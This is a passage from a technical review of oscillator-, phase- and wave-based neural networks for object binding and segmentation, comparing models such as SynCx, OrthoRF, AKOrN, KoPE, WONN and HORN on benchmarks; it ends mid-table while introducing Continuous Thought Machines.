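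Cosine binding scored 0.397 on Pascal VOC, against 0.407 for the gate, but did better on photographs of food. With neither mechanism, the network did no better than rectangles. The exact formula therefore matters little, as long as an input counts for less when it points away from the others. Löwe and colleagues point out that self-attention also weights inputs by how well they match, although it compares whole vectors of features instead of individual features. Because cosine binding has to store a factor for every connection and every image, it needed 8,400 megabytes of memory in their tests, while the gate needed 240.

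### Feeding the phases back

A horizontal bar and a vertical bar that meet may be parts of one letter T or edges of two overlapping squares. A small patch around the junction doesn't contain enough information to decide. In *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery*, Gopalakrishnan, Stanić and colleagues (2024) argued that a network has to settle such cases over several passes, as MAGIC did, so that information can spread from one patch to the next. Their network, SynCx, starts with random phases. The output phases of each pass become the next pass's input phases, while the input magnitudes always come from the image. SynCx makes three passes in most experiments, and training reduces the average reconstruction error over all of them.

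SynCx uses complex-valued weights instead of a gate or a contrastive term. Multiplying by a complex weight multiplies the magnitudes and adds the phases, so a unit can respond to a particular phase difference. Suppose a unit has two inputs of magnitude 1, and its weights also have magnitude 1, with phases of 0 and −120 degrees. If the second input is 120 degrees ahead of the first, the weights align them and the sum has magnitude 2. If the inputs have the same phase, the sum has magnitude 1. Such a unit in effect detects two features that belong to different objects. A real weight can only keep a phase or reverse it, so it cannot be tuned to 120 degrees.

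Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared the networks on the three colour collections, using FG-ARI:

| Network | Tetrominoes | dSprites | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex AutoEncoder | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| with redesigned decoder | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| with contrastive training as well | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Rotating features | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| SynCx | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

SynCx did clearly better than rotating features on Tetrominoes, where blocks often share a colour, and slightly worse on the other two. It used fewer than a million adjustable numbers, compared with 6.6 to 22.6 million for rotating features. On a grayscale version of CLEVR, SynCx's score fell to 0.45 and that of rotating features fell to 0.22, so both had relied on colour, but rotating features more heavily.

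SynCx learns to use phase because it has to compress the image. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues kept the grid at full size in every layer, the reconstruction error fell by about 97 per cent, but the binding score on Tetrominoes fell from 0.89 to 0.10. With enough room to copy the image, the network didn't need to record which parts went together, so good reconstruction is not enough to produce binding. In the Complex AutoEncoder, by contrast, the size of the bottleneck made little difference, but the model failed without its gate.

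Repeated passes also helped. On dSprites, SynCx scored 0.57 when trained with one pass, 0.81 with two and 0.82 with three. Running the three-pass network for up to six passes didn't change its score, which suggests that the phases had settled. SynCx is therefore recurrent, but its units don't oscillate either, because their phases move from random starting values towards stable ones.

### One axis for each object

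All these networks need a clustering algorithm to convert phases or directions into objects. K-means gives each pixel exactly one label, which is awkward where one object covers another, and researchers usually leave these areas out of the score. Touska, Fagginger Auer and colleagues (2026) remove the clustering step in *OrthoRF* (Orthogonal Rotating Features). They start from rotating features and train the network to put each object on its own axis, so that one of the n numbers in a vector is large and the others are small.

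They do this in two ways. In every layer, the n numbers for a feature pass through a softmax, the operation that self-attention uses for its weights. It turns the five numbers 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 into 0.93 and four values of about 0.02. The training error also includes a penalty when two axes carry similar patterns of features at the end of the encoder. Both are necessary. On images of four shapes, ordinary rotating features with five dimensions scored 0.975. Adding only the softmax lowered the score to 0.628 and adding only the penalty lowered it to 0.853, but adding both raised it to 0.9995.

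Each axis's object is then read out as the set of pixels with values above 0.1 on that axis. A pixel can exceed 0.1 on two axes, so it can belong to two overlapping objects. Touska and colleagues read these values in the last layer, just before the gated magnitude scales them. At this point the maps show complete shapes, including the parts behind other objects, which the scaling then suppresses. They suggest that the network has learned what whole shapes look like and fills in the hidden parts, while the magnitude records what is visible.

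On the four-shape images, OrthoRF reached an MBO of about 0.98 when scored on complete outlines, including the overlaps, compared with 0.80 for rotating features. Applying k-means to OrthoRF's normal output gave only 0.82, so most of the gain comes from reading the earlier map and letting a pixel belong to more than one object. Rotating features with k-means could not have reached 0.98 however well they separated the shapes, because k-means assigns each shared pixel to only one shape.

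OrthoRF also did well on visible parts. It scored 0.996 on images of a digit with a shape. On images with two to four random shapes, it scored 0.833, compared with 0.744 for rotating features and 0.713 for a network of Kuramoto oscillators. Touska and colleagues also made images resembling electron-microscope pictures of computer chips, with four layers of repeated patterns that heavily cover one another. OrthoRF scored 0.991 on these and rotating features 0.955. With added noise, OrthoRF scored 0.836 and rotating features 0.704.

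Giving each object an axis makes the directions easier to read, but it fixes the number of axes in advance, much like a number of slots, and phase was supposed to avoid that limit. Ordinary rotating features did better when there were fewer axes than objects. Training took about twice as many steps as for rotating features, and several objects occasionally shared an axis. Touska and colleagues used black-and-white versions of the four-shape images because rotating features are sensitive to colour, and they leave colour images to future work.

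## What changes when units pull one another into phase?

In the Complex AutoEncoder and its successors, units in the same layer don't act on one another. Miyato and colleagues built a network of artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons (AKOrN), which rotate and pull on one another within each layer according to a version of the Kuramoto model. Training sets the couplings between them. Groups form over a series of steps, so the network can run for more steps on a hard input.

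### One step of AKOrN

An AKOrN unit is a vector of N numbers whose length is always 1, so it is a point on a circle when N is 2 and on a sphere when N is larger. Unlike the length of a rotating feature, this fixed length can't record whether a feature is present, so Miyato and colleagues expect the network to do poorly on tasks that require remembering whether something occurred.

At each step, unit i first computes a change:

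Δxᵢ = Ωᵢxᵢ + Proj(cᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ)

The rotation term, Ωᵢxᵢ, corresponds to the natural frequency. The coupling from unit j to unit i, Jᵢⱼ, is a small matrix that can turn or stretch xⱼ, so unit j can pull unit i towards a direction other than unit j's own. The vector cᵢ comes from the image and stays the same at every step, so it acts like an extra, fixed oscillator that biases unit i towards one direction.

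Proj(y) = y − (y·xᵢ)xᵢ is a projection. It removes the part of the total pull that lies along xᵢ, which would only change the unit's length, and leaves the sideways part, which turns the unit. The unit then takes a step of size γ, and dividing by the new length puts it back on the sphere:

new xᵢ = (xᵢ + γΔxᵢ) / |xᵢ + γΔxᵢ|

Suppose N is 2 and the unit is at (1, 0), or 0 degrees. Its only neighbour is at (0.6, 0.8), or about 53 degrees, and the coupling leaves the neighbour's vector unchanged. The input is (0.3, 0.2), the rotation term is (0, 0.1) and γ is 0.5.

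1. The neighbour and the input add up to (0.9, 1.0).
2. The projection removes the 0.9, which lies along the unit's own direction, and leaves (0, 1.0).
3. The rotation term raises this to (0, 1.1).
4. Adding half of it to (1, 0) gives (1, 0.55), which has a length of about 1.14.
5. Dividing by that length gives (0.88, 0.48), or 29 degrees.

The unit has turned more than halfway to where its neighbour was, while the neighbour has also moved. The neighbour contributed 0.8, the sine of 53 degrees, to the sideways pull. With N = 2, no input and plain numbers as couplings, the continuous form of the equation is the Kuramoto model.

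The couplings can be convolutional or attention-based. Convolutional couplings connect each unit only to nearby units and are the same for every image. The network recomputes attention-based couplings at every step from the oscillators' current states, which is one way to address the problem of segregation.

After a fixed number of steps, a readout adds up the oscillators with learned weights and keeps only the lengths of the sums. Two oscillators at 0 and 60 degrees add up to a vector of length 1.73, and turning both by 90 degrees doesn't change that length, so the readout responds to the difference between them and ignores their global phase. This is always true if the weights are plain numbers. AKOrN's weights are matrices, so training can produce a readout that ignores global phase but doesn't guarantee it. The lengths become the input c of the next block of layers or, in the last block,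 the network's output.

### When the energy falls

Miyato and colleagues also define an energy, a single number that is low when the oscillators agree with their couplings and inputs:

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ xᵢ·Jᵢⱼxⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢ·xᵢ

Two oscillators with no input and a coupling of 1 in both directions have an energy E of −1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in opposite directions. John Hopfield's 1982 memory network has a similar energy for units that are either on or off.

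Miyato and colleagues prove that E never rises if the couplings are plain numbers and equal in both directions, all oscillators share one rotation, and that rotation leaves every input vector unchanged. Such a rotation changes none of the angles that E depends on. The projected pull never turns an oscillator away from the total pull on it, so it can only lower E or leave it unchanged. In two dimensions, a rotation moves every vector except zero, so the guarantee requires either no rotation or no input.

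The trained networks don't meet these conditions. Their couplings are asymmetric, because the networks performed better that way, and in the attention version the couplings also change from step to step. The proof also assumes continuous time, while the network takes finite steps. Miyato and colleagues found that the energy still tended to fall in practice, and they used this on Sudoku.

### Finding objects

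For object discovery, Miyato and colleagues trained AKOrN without labels or reconstruction. The network received two altered versions of each image, for example with different crops and colours, and learned to give them similar outputs while giving other images different ones. The matched network applied the same self-attention layer repeatedly, with roughly the same number of adjustable values and the same training settings, but updated its units in the ordinary way. These are the FG-ARI scores, out of 100:

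| Images | Matched network | AKOrN |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrominoes | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| dSprites | 68.1 | 78.3 |
| CLEVR | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| Two to four random shapes | 57.0 | 71.3 |
| CLEVRTex (textured objects and backgrounds) | 76.3 | 80.5 |

The Kuramoto updates improved scores on all five datasets. But the matched network scored 82.5 on CLEVR, well above the score of about 65 for rotating features, so the oscillators account for less than half of AKOrN's lead over earlier synchrony networks. With convolutional couplings, AKOrN scored 59.0 on CLEVR, which suggests that attention contributed more than the oscillators did.

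AKOrN was also much better at separating objects than at outlining them. Its MBO on CLEVR was 45.5, compared with 60.8 for rotating features. AKOrN divides the image into a coarse grid of 16 by 16 patches. Running the network on slightly shifted copies of the image produced a finer grid, which raised FG-ARI, a score that ignores the background, to 94.6 but did not improve MBO, which was 44.7.

These scores are only indirect evidence that AKOrN tags objects with phase. The clustering algorithm received the readout's lengths, not the oscillators' directions. The results therefore show that the oscillators helped produce features that differ between objects, but not that each object had its own direction.

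Unlike earlier synchrony networks, AKOrN also worked on photographs without relying on another trained network. After training on ImageNet, it reached an MBO of 50.3 on Pascal VOC, compared with 44.3 for DINO and 40.7 for rotating features applied to DINO's output. These networks differ from AKOrN in design and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Kuramoto updates.

### Sudoku with fewer clues

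Sudoku tests whether a network can satisfy many constraints at once, but it hardly tests binding. The network has a separate vector for each of the 81 squares, so each digit is already tied to its square.

AKOrN and the matched network trained on 9,000 puzzles with 31 to 42 given digits, running for 16 steps on each. Both then solved more than 99 per cent of new puzzles of this kind. Miyato and colleagues also tested them on harder puzzles with 17 to 34 given digits. With 16 steps, AKOrN solved 16.6 per cent of these and the matched network 14.1 per cent, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

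AKOrN's advantage appeared when it ran for longer: with 128 steps, it solved 51.7 per cent of the harder puzzles. The matched network solved 34.4 per cent with 32 steps, but its accuracy on the easier puzzles fell to 95.7 per cent.

The oscillators for the blank squares start in random directions, so repeated runs can give different answers. Low-energy answers tended to be correct, so Miyato and colleagues ran AKOrN many times on each puzzle and kept the answer with the lowest energy. This raised accuracy to 81.6 per cent with 100 runs, and to 89.5 per cent with more and longer runs. They report the settings for the 89.5 per cent result inconsistently, as both 128 steps with 4,096 runs and 512 steps with 1,000 runs. The matched network had only one attempt at each puzzle, so the single-run accuracies, 51.7 per cent for AKOrN and 34.4 per cent for the matched network, are a fairer measure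 of what the Kuramoto updates add.

### Does the robustness hold up?

Miyato and colleagues also trained AKOrN to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then tested it with an adversarial attack, which makes small changes to a photograph, here at most 8 levels out of 255 per pixel value, so that the classifier gets it wrong. A convolutional AKOrN classified 88.9 per cent of the original photographs correctly and 58.9 per cent under attack. The matched network scored 93.5 per cent on the originals and 0 under attack. Networks normally resist such attacks only if their training includes attacked images, and AKOrN's did not.

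Claims of robustness to adversarial attacks need checking, because most earlier defences failed under closer study. The attacks follow the gradient, which measures how small changes to the pixels affect the classifier's error. AKOrN's random starting directions make the gradient noisy, so an attack could fail because of the noise even if the network isn't robust. Miyato and colleagues therefore used an attack that averages over random starts.

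In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with an attack that averaged over 20 random starts. AKOrN kept 65.0 per cent accuracy, while a standard convolutional network kept 0.3 per cent. Pretraining AKOrN to predict one altered view of an image from another raised its accuracy under attack to 76.6 per cent. A pretrained version with fixed starting directions scored 76.8 per cent, so random starts probably don't explain the robustness.

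One of their checks is a reason for caution about the pretrained version of AKOrN. Images altered to fool a different network reduced its accuracy to 70.6 per cent, while a direct attack reduced it only to 76.6 per cent. A thorough direct attack should lower accuracy at least as much as images made for another network, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower the score. AKOrN without pretraining didn't show this problem.

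The robustness has therefore held up in one retest, but only with N = 2. With N = 4, accuracy under attack was 0 in Miyato and colleagues' test and no more than about 4 per cent in any of Habibi and colleagues' tests. The object discovery and Sudoku results come from networks with N = 4, because N = 2 did badly on both tasks. No version of AKOrN has yet shown both the robustness and the binding. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators hold one another too tightly for an attack to move them separately, but they have not tested this explanation.

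### Phases beside ordinary activations

In AKOrN, the oscillators take the place of ordinary units. Other networks keep ordinary activations and use Kuramoto updates to give them phases. Muzellec, Alamia and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, did this in the first layer of a classifier called KomplexNet. It receives images of two handwritten digits and has to name both. An ordinary convolution provides the magnitudes, and the phases start at random and follow this equation:

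dθᵢ/dt = η Σₖ (rᵢₖ − ε) tanh(aₖ) sin(θₖ − θᵢ)

Here η sets the speed, rᵢₖ is a learned coupling between nearby units, and ε is a repulsion between all units. The tanh term depends on the magnitude aₖ, so units in blank areas have little influence. As in LEGION, local attraction competes with global repulsion. Later layers use Reichert and Serre's gate.

KomplexNet, like MAGIC, learned to group from labelled examples. Its training masks showed which pixels belonged to which digit. One term in the loss fell as the phases within each digit became more alike and the digits' average phases spread around the circle.

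Muzellec and colleagues compared KomplexNet with a similar network that kept random phases and with another that took ideal phases from the true masks. KomplexNet performed worse than the random-phase network at first, but overtook it after seven steps and matched the ideal-phase network after about ten. On overlapping or noisy digits, which it had not been trained on, it beat an ordinary real-valued network by 10 to 15 per cent. A second version, in which later layers also influenced the first layer's phases, did better still. The random-phase comparison shows that good phases help recognition, but neither the random-phase network nor the real-valued one learned from the masks, so some of KomplexNet's advantage may come from the extra supervision.

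This task involves binding when the digits overlap, because the network has to assign each stroke to the right digit. When the digits are far apart, their positions already separate them.

*GASPnet* (Alamia, Muzellec and colleagues, 2025) adds phases to every layer of a classifier. In the convolutional layers, all the units at one position share a phase, so phase can group positions but cannot assign two features at the same position to different objects. The coupling between two positions depends on how well their activities match, which the network measures as self-attention does. The network multiplies each signal between layers by 1 + α cos(phase difference). With α = 1, a signal doubles if the phases match, stays the same if they differ by 90 degrees and disappears if they differ by 180.

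GASPnet also learned from masks. It scored close to 100 per cent on clean images of two separate digits, but so did an ordinary network of the same size, so the task didn't require phases. When Alamia and colleagues added random noise to pixel brightness, which neither network had seen in training, GASPnet did better than the ordinary network from the third step onward at every noise level. This resistance to noise is useful, but it isn't direct evidence of binding.

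### An evolving phase in a vision transformer

In *Kuramoto Oscillatory Phase Encoding* (KoPE), Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) added phases to vision transformers. Each image patch has a set of phases as well as its usual feature vector. The phases start at values based on the patch's position and take one Kuramoto step per layer, with couplings that depend on how similar the patches' features are. KoPE leaves out natural frequencies, since only phase differences matter.

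The phases affect self-attention by rotating the vectors that the transformer compares. Suppose two patches match perfectly on a pair of features and have a similarity score of 2 when their phases are equal. If their phases differ by 60 degrees, the score falls to 1, and if they differ by 180 degrees, it falls to −2. Patches with similar phases can therefore attend to each other more strongly.

KoPE adds 1 to 2 per cent to a transformer's parameters and about 20 per cent to its computation. On ImageNet, the transformer with KoPE matched the ordinary one with about 20 per cent less training data. When Xiao and colleagues kept the phases fixed at their starting values, the advantage disappeared. The advantage therefore depends on the phases changing with the image, although this doesn't show that they have to synchronize.

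Two of the tests required dividing photographs into labelled regions. On ADE20K, where the network gives each pixel a category, KoPE raised the average overlap with the true regions from 44.1 to 46.9 per cent. This is weak evidence of binding, since two neighbouring cars can have the same label. On COCO, where the network also had to separate individual objects, the quality score for countable objects rose from 60.3 to 61.7. That task requires binding, but both networks learned it from labelled masks, and the gain was modest.

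KoPE also helped on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Accuracy rose from 54.7 to 56.8 per cent on the first version and from 7.3 to 9.8 per cent on the second. Many of these puzzles involve objects made of several squares, so better grouping could help, but the scores don't measure grouping separately from other skills.

### Winfree coupling

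In the Kuramoto model, the pull between two oscillators depends only on the difference between their phases. Arthur Winfree's 1967 model splits the pull into two parts:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + S(θᵢ) Σⱼ cᵢⱼ I(θⱼ)

The influence I depends on the phase of the oscillator that sends the signal, the sensitivity S depends on the phase of the one that receives it, and cᵢⱼ is the coupling. Dai and Song (2026), in *Winfree Oscillatory Neural Network*, built a network called WONN on this equation. In one version, S is the cosine and I is the sine, which gives

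cos θᵢ sin θⱼ = ½ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ) + ½ sin(θⱼ + θᵢ)

The first term is Kuramoto coupling at half strength. The second depends on where the two oscillators are in their cycles. If the sender is 30 degrees ahead of the receiver and the coupling is 1, the Kuramoto pull is always 0.5. The Winfree pull is 0.5 if the receiver is at 0 degrees, 0 if it is at 90 degrees and −0.25 if it is at 120 degrees. The negative value means that the coupling pushes the two oscillators apart.

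Dai and Song value Winfree coupling because it allows a wider range of patterns. It has a drawback for binding, because a phase tag should work the same way wherever it falls in the cycle. Under this coupling, two features could attract each other at one pair of phases and repel each other at another, even if the phase difference is the same.

In WONN, the image sets the natural frequencies, the phases start at random, and attention provides the couplings. S and I can be the fixed functions above or small learned networks. A version with learned functions correctly classified 76.8 per cent of test images on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with about twice as many trainable parameters, scored 76.9 per cent, and a smaller AKOrN scored 67.5 per cent. KoPE had added phases to an existing design, but WONN showed that a network can rely on oscillators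 throughout and still compete on a large benchmark.

On Maze-hard, a network has to find the shortest path through a 30-by-30 maze. WONN solved 76.2 per cent of the mazes in a single run, and choosing the lowest-energy answer from 32 runs raised this to 80.1 per cent. AKOrN solved 36.2 per cent. TRM, a small recurrent network, solved 85.3 per cent, but it had about 7 million parameters to WONN's 0.4 million and also trained on rotated and mirrored mazes. WONN's early steps produced many fragments of possible paths, which later merged into a single path. This is a kind of grouping, but each square of the maze has its own place in the network, so the task doesn't require keeping the features of several objects apart.

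ImageNet doesn't require it either, because each image has a single correct label. After WONN processed an image, its phases formed two clusters about 180 degrees apart. One cluster corresponded to broad regions of the object and the other to its edges and finer details. With the fixed functions, this may be because the cosine is zero at 90 and 270 degrees, so there is no pull on an oscillator at either phase. The clusters separated different aspects of one object, whereas binding by synchrony would give all of its features the same phase.

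## What do travelling waves and oscillating recurrent networks contribute?

Binding by synchrony usually requires all the units for one object to share a phase. In a travelling wave, the phase instead changes smoothly with position. Researchers have used waves to separate objects in images. They have also used waves and oscillating units to help networks remember sequences and learn faster, but neither of these is binding. Most of this work uses recurrent networks, in which the activity at one step feeds into the next.

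### How a wave forms and what it carries

If each oscillator in a row lags its left neighbour by 30 degrees, it peaks a twelfth of a cycle later, so the peak moves along the row to the right. The lag can come from differences in natural frequency, as it did for the two oscillators that locked 30 degrees apart, or from the time a signal takes to travel from one unit to the next.

Delay is the more likely cause of travelling waves in the visual cortex. *Transformers and Cortical Waves* (Muller, Churchland and Sejnowski, 2024) describes how a small visual stimulus sets off a wave that spreads across the cortex's map of visual space, at the same speed as signals in the long horizontal fibres that link distant neurons. The wave's centre gives the location of the stimulus, and its radius gives the time since the stimulus appeared. For example, if a wave travels 0.2 millimetres per millisecond,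 a radius of 4 millimetres means the stimulus appeared 20 milliseconds ago.

*Waves traveling over a map of visual space can ignite short-term predictions* tested this idea in a simulated network. A point appeared at a random place and time, and a simple classifier had to work out both from the network's final state. The classifier was always right when the network had recurrent connections, which produced a wave. Without them, the point left only a stationary bump of activity, and the classifier did no better than chance.

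A wave can preserve past inputs even if nothing oscillates. In *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023), Keller, Welling and colleagues arranged units in rings and set the initial weights so that each unit copied its neighbour at every step. Suppose the same input arrives at steps 1 and 3. By step 3 the first input has moved two places along the ring, so the two stay separate. If each unit kept its own activity instead, the inputs would add up in one place and their timing would be lost.

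In one test, networks had to reproduce ten symbols after a run of blanks. The wave network did this perfectly even after 480 blanks. A similar network, whose starting weights made each unit hold its own activity, had trouble after about 10, even with more than 30 times as many parameters. The wave network was also better at recognising handwritten digits when it received the pixels one at a time in a scrambled order (96.7 against 92.5 per cent), but slightly worse when they came in the normal order. Much of the wave network's advantage came from its starting weights, since giving the other network similar ones greatly reduced that network's errors on the copying test. These tests all measure memory. The wave ties each input to the moment it arrived, but none of the tests measures whether the network can identify which features belong to the same object.

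Neuroscientists disagree about whether waves in the brain do anything useful or are a by-product of other activity. One objection is that a wave crossing the visual map would disrupt the processing of whatever else is in view. Muller and colleagues reply that fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons in a patch of cortex fire as a wave passes, so the wave adjusts the neurons' responses without overwhelming them. A 2026 review in *Neuron*, by Lyle Muller, Alexandra Busch, Zachary Davis and John Reynolds, treats waves as a means of computation. According to the Salk Institute's *Why do we have traveling brain waves?* (2026), the review proposes four functions in the visual cortex: adjusting perception from moment to moment, representing recent inputs, predicting the next ones, and storing and replaying sequences of events. Grouping the features of an object isn't one of the four, so the evidence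 that waves can help with it comes mainly from artificial networks.

### A different wave in each object

Liboni, Budzinski and colleagues (2025), in *Image segmentation with traveling waves in an exactly solvable recurrent neural network*, built a network with one node per pixel. The state of each node is a complex number, and at every step node n follows this rule:

new xₙ = iωₙxₙ + ε Σₘ aₙₘxₘ

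Here i is the imaginary unit, and multiplying by it turns an arrow by 90 degrees. The pixel's brightness sets ωₙ, which acts as a natural frequency. The coupling aₙₘ is α exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two nodes, so nearby nodes affect each other most. The number ε scales all the couplings.

Suppose a node's state is an arrow of length 1 at 0 degrees, and its neighbours contribute an identical arrow. If ω is 1, the new state is the neighbours' arrow plus an arrow of length 1 at 90 degrees, so the node's phase becomes 45 degrees. If the pixel is darker and ω is 0.5, the phase becomes about 27 degrees. Brighter pixels therefore turn their nodes faster, while the couplings pull the phases of nearby nodes together.

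The full method has four stages:

1. The nodes start with random states, and the couplings reach across much of the image. The phases settle into two groups, one for the background and one for all the objects.
2. After 60 steps, the method disconnects the background nodes.
3. The remaining nodes start again from new random states with much shorter-range couplings. A different wave now develops in each object.
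4. The method compares the phases of every pair of nodes over a period of time. The similarity is 1 if two nodes always have the same phase, 0.5 if they stay 60 degrees apart, and close to 0 if the gap between them drifts through the whole cycle. K-means then sorts the nodes into objects according to these similarities.

Liboni and colleagues searched for good values of the coupling settings using two images, each with two shapes, and then used the same values for every other image, so the couplings don't come from training in the usual sense.

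### Why the waves separate objects

The update rule only multiplies states by fixed numbers and adds them, so it is linear and has an exact solution. The rule can be written as a matrix B, with the image's brightness values on the diagonal and the couplings elsewhere. An eigenvector of B is a pattern of activity across the nodes that each step turns and rescales as a whole, without changing its shape. The number that does the turning and rescaling is its eigenvalue, λ. Any starting state is a sum of these patterns, so the state after k steps is

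x(k) = c₁λ₁ᵏv₁ + c₂λ₂ᵏv₂ + …

where the v's are the patterns and the c's depend on the random start. Patterns with large eigenvalues soon dominate. If one eigenvalue has a magnitude of 1.1 and another has a magnitude of 1, the first pattern grows about 117 times larger relative to the second over 50 steps.

For an image of a triangle and a square, the strongest pattern's phases ranged from 0 to 90 degrees across the triangle but were almost the same throughout the square, so it produced a wave only in the triangle. The next three patterns produced a wave around the square while the triangle stayed in synchrony. When the shapes were in different places, the patterns moved with them, although the couplings were the same.

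The patterns follow the objects because the couplings are short-range. If two shapes had no connections between them, B would split into two independent parts, and each pattern could be confined to one shape. The real network comes close to this once the background is gone, because the only links between separate shapes cross a gap and are weak. The shapes differ in phase because the nodes start at random phases and then interact mostly within their own shape. No coupling pushes the shapes towards different phases, whereas negative couplings do this in other networks.

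The grouping rule is simple. As in LEGION, the network groups nearby pixels of similar brightness, so a simpler program could also separate white shapes that don't overlap.

### What the wave network can segment

Liboni and colleagues tested the network on 1,000 images of two shapes that didn't overlap, and it put 93 per cent of pixels in the right group. With three shapes, it grouped 86 per cent correctly. It also separated the objects in five photographs, including one of ten coins on a dark background and one of a bear outdoors. That is impressive for a network whose settings were chosen using two simple images, but five photographs are too few to tell how often it would succeed on others.

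It has several weaknesses:

- **Size:** The range of the couplings has to suit the size of the objects. Liboni and colleagues suggest running several networks with different ranges in parallel, but they have not yet done so.
- **Overlap:** When two white shapes overlap, the waves meet in the shared area, and its phases fit either shape. A difference in brightness makes the shapes easier to separate, but with too much overlap the waves become indistinguishable. Liboni and colleagues didn't consider shapes that overlap completely.
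- **Time:** The lengths of the arrows eventually grow without limit or shrink to zero, so the method has to read the phases before then.

The network represents only one feature, brightness, at each location, so it shows that waves can group locations into objects, but not that they can attach the right colour to the right shape.

### Reading a unit's activity over time

Hitting a drum sends waves out to its edge, where they bounce back. The returning waves carry information about the edge, which is why a larger drum has a lower pitch. Doubling the side of a square drum halves its lowest frequency. Someone could therefore work out the drum's size from the sound recorded by a microphone above its centre.

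Jacobs, Budzinski and colleagues (2025), in *Traveling Waves Integrate Spatial Information Through Time*, used this idea to give units in a network information about distant parts of an image. They first simulated square drums on a grid in which each unit was connected only to its neighbours. The frequencies at the centre closely matched the theory. Frequencies usually identify a drum's shape, although mathematicians have found differently shaped drums that sound exactly the same.

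They then trained a network of locally coupled oscillators to label every pixel with the class of its object, such as "hexagon" or "3". A few convolutional layers set each oscillator's starting state, natural frequency and damping (how quickly its oscillation fades) from a small area of the image. In the polygon images, the trained network used different natural frequencies inside and outside a shape, so waves bounced off the outline. After 100 steps, a readout classified each pixel from its oscillator's whole history of activity.

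On white polygons with three to six sides, the network labelled more than 99 per cent of pixels correctly. A pixel in the middle of a hexagon looks the same as one in the middle of a square, so information about the shape must have travelled there from the corners.

On handwritten digits, the network labelled 90 per cent of digit pixels correctly when the readout combined all the time steps with learned weights, but only 50 per cent when it received the final state alone. A simple average over time gave 46 per cent, so the useful information was in how the activity changed. Jacobs and colleagues point out that AKOrN also produces waves but passes only its final state to the readout.

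The hardest test used images of one to four digits that didn't overlap. Jacobs and colleagues compared their network with U-Nets, standard segmentation networks that shrink an image to combine information from distant places and then enlarge it again. The results are averages over 12 training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign:

| Network | Parameters | Digit pixels labelled correctly |
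|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 31,000 | 66 ± 27% |
| Wave network | 55,000 | 96 ± 1% |
| U-Net | 69,000 | 90 ± 10% |
| U-Net | 122,000 | 97 ± 0% |
| U-Net | 190,000 | 98 ± 0% |

The wave network performed better than a slightly larger U-Net and trained more reliably, but even larger U-Nets performed a little better than the wave network. It also took much longer to run because it calculated the waves in many small steps.

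These results concern spreading information across an image, which is only part of binding. The network has to combine the parts of a digit to recognise it, but two 3s in one image get the same label, so it doesn't need to tell them apart. It also learned from labelled pixels, unlike the networks for unsupervised object discovery. Jacobs and colleagues see a link with binding by synchrony, since the units within an object can have stable phase differences without having equal phases. Their scores don't test whether those phase differences identify individual objects.

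A recurrent network without built-in oscillators also learned to produce waves on these tasks. It labelled 79 per cent of digit pixels correctly when the readout received the network's whole history. Waves may therefore be a natural solution when units can communicate only with their neighbours.

### Units that ring

Effenberger, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *The functional role of oscillatory dynamics in neocortical circuits*, asked whether oscillation itself helps a network learn. Each unit in their harmonic oscillator recurrent network (HORN) behaves like a weight on a spring. Carvalho, Ulmann and colleagues (2025), in *An analog-electronic implementation of a harmonic oscillator recurrent neural network*, which describes a four-unit electronic version, give the equation as

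d²x/dt² + 2γ dx/dt + ω²x = F

Here x is the unit's displacement, ω is its natural frequency, γ is its damping and F is the push it receives from the input and the other units. A single push makes the unit oscillate near its natural frequency until the damping stops it. Repeated pushes near that frequency build up a large response, called resonance. If γ is greater than ω, the unit returns to rest without oscillating.

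The main task was to recognise a handwritten digit from its 784 pixels, presented one at a time, row by row. The image is 28 pixels wide, so a vertical line produces a bright pixel every 28 steps. Units with a period of about 28 steps resonate with this signal, and networks with natural periods near 28 steps did best.

HORNs learned faster and tolerated noise better than ordinary recurrent networks. Effenberger and colleagues compared them with networks of simple units and with LSTMs and GRUs, which use gates to control what they retain. The networks had roughly equal numbers of parameters, and the HORNs' advantage was greatest among small networks. Some networks of leaky integrators, which accumulate input and gradually lose it, also performed well after careful tuning.

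A more direct test changed only the units' settings. Accuracy fell when damping was high enough to stop the units from oscillating, which suggests that oscillation itself contributed to the results. But Keller and colleagues' network showed that memory can also improve without oscillation.

Giving the units different natural frequencies helped on harder inputs. When the pixels were scrambled, networks with mixed frequencies learned faster and performed better than networks with a single, carefully tuned frequency. They also tolerated noise better. With pixels in the normal order, both kinds reached about the same performance. A mixture of frequencies lets a network respond to patterns on several timescales and retain information for different lengths of time. In another test, which presented two inputs in sequence, a classifier could recover both inputs for longer from the activity of a mixed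 network than from that of a single-frequency network.

Synchrony across the whole network decreased as HORNs learned. In untrained networks with one shared frequency, the units tended to oscillate together, while trained networks produced more varied patterns that differed between digits. Binding by synchrony requires synchrony within groups, not across the whole network, so this decrease doesn't count against it. But each image contained only one digit, so the experiment couldn't show whether separate groups formed for separate objects. Effenberger and colleagues suggest that a slower upper layer could help a faster lower one bind features. Their two-layer networks recognised digits better than single-layer ones, but that task doesn't measure binding.

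### Correlated histories as a representation

The Continuous Thought Machine, from the company Sakana AI, uses the word "synchronization" for something broader than matching phases. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Thought Machines*, gave every neuron its own small network, which calculates the neuron's next activity from its recent inputs. The model runs for a series of internal steps even if the image doesn't change. It then multiplies the activities of two neurons at each step and adds up the products:

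Sₐᵦ = Σₜ zₐ(t) zᵦ(t)

For example, suppose neuron A has the activities 1, −1, 1, −1. These are its scores with four other neurons, before any rescaling:

| Other neuron's activities | Score with A |
|---|---|
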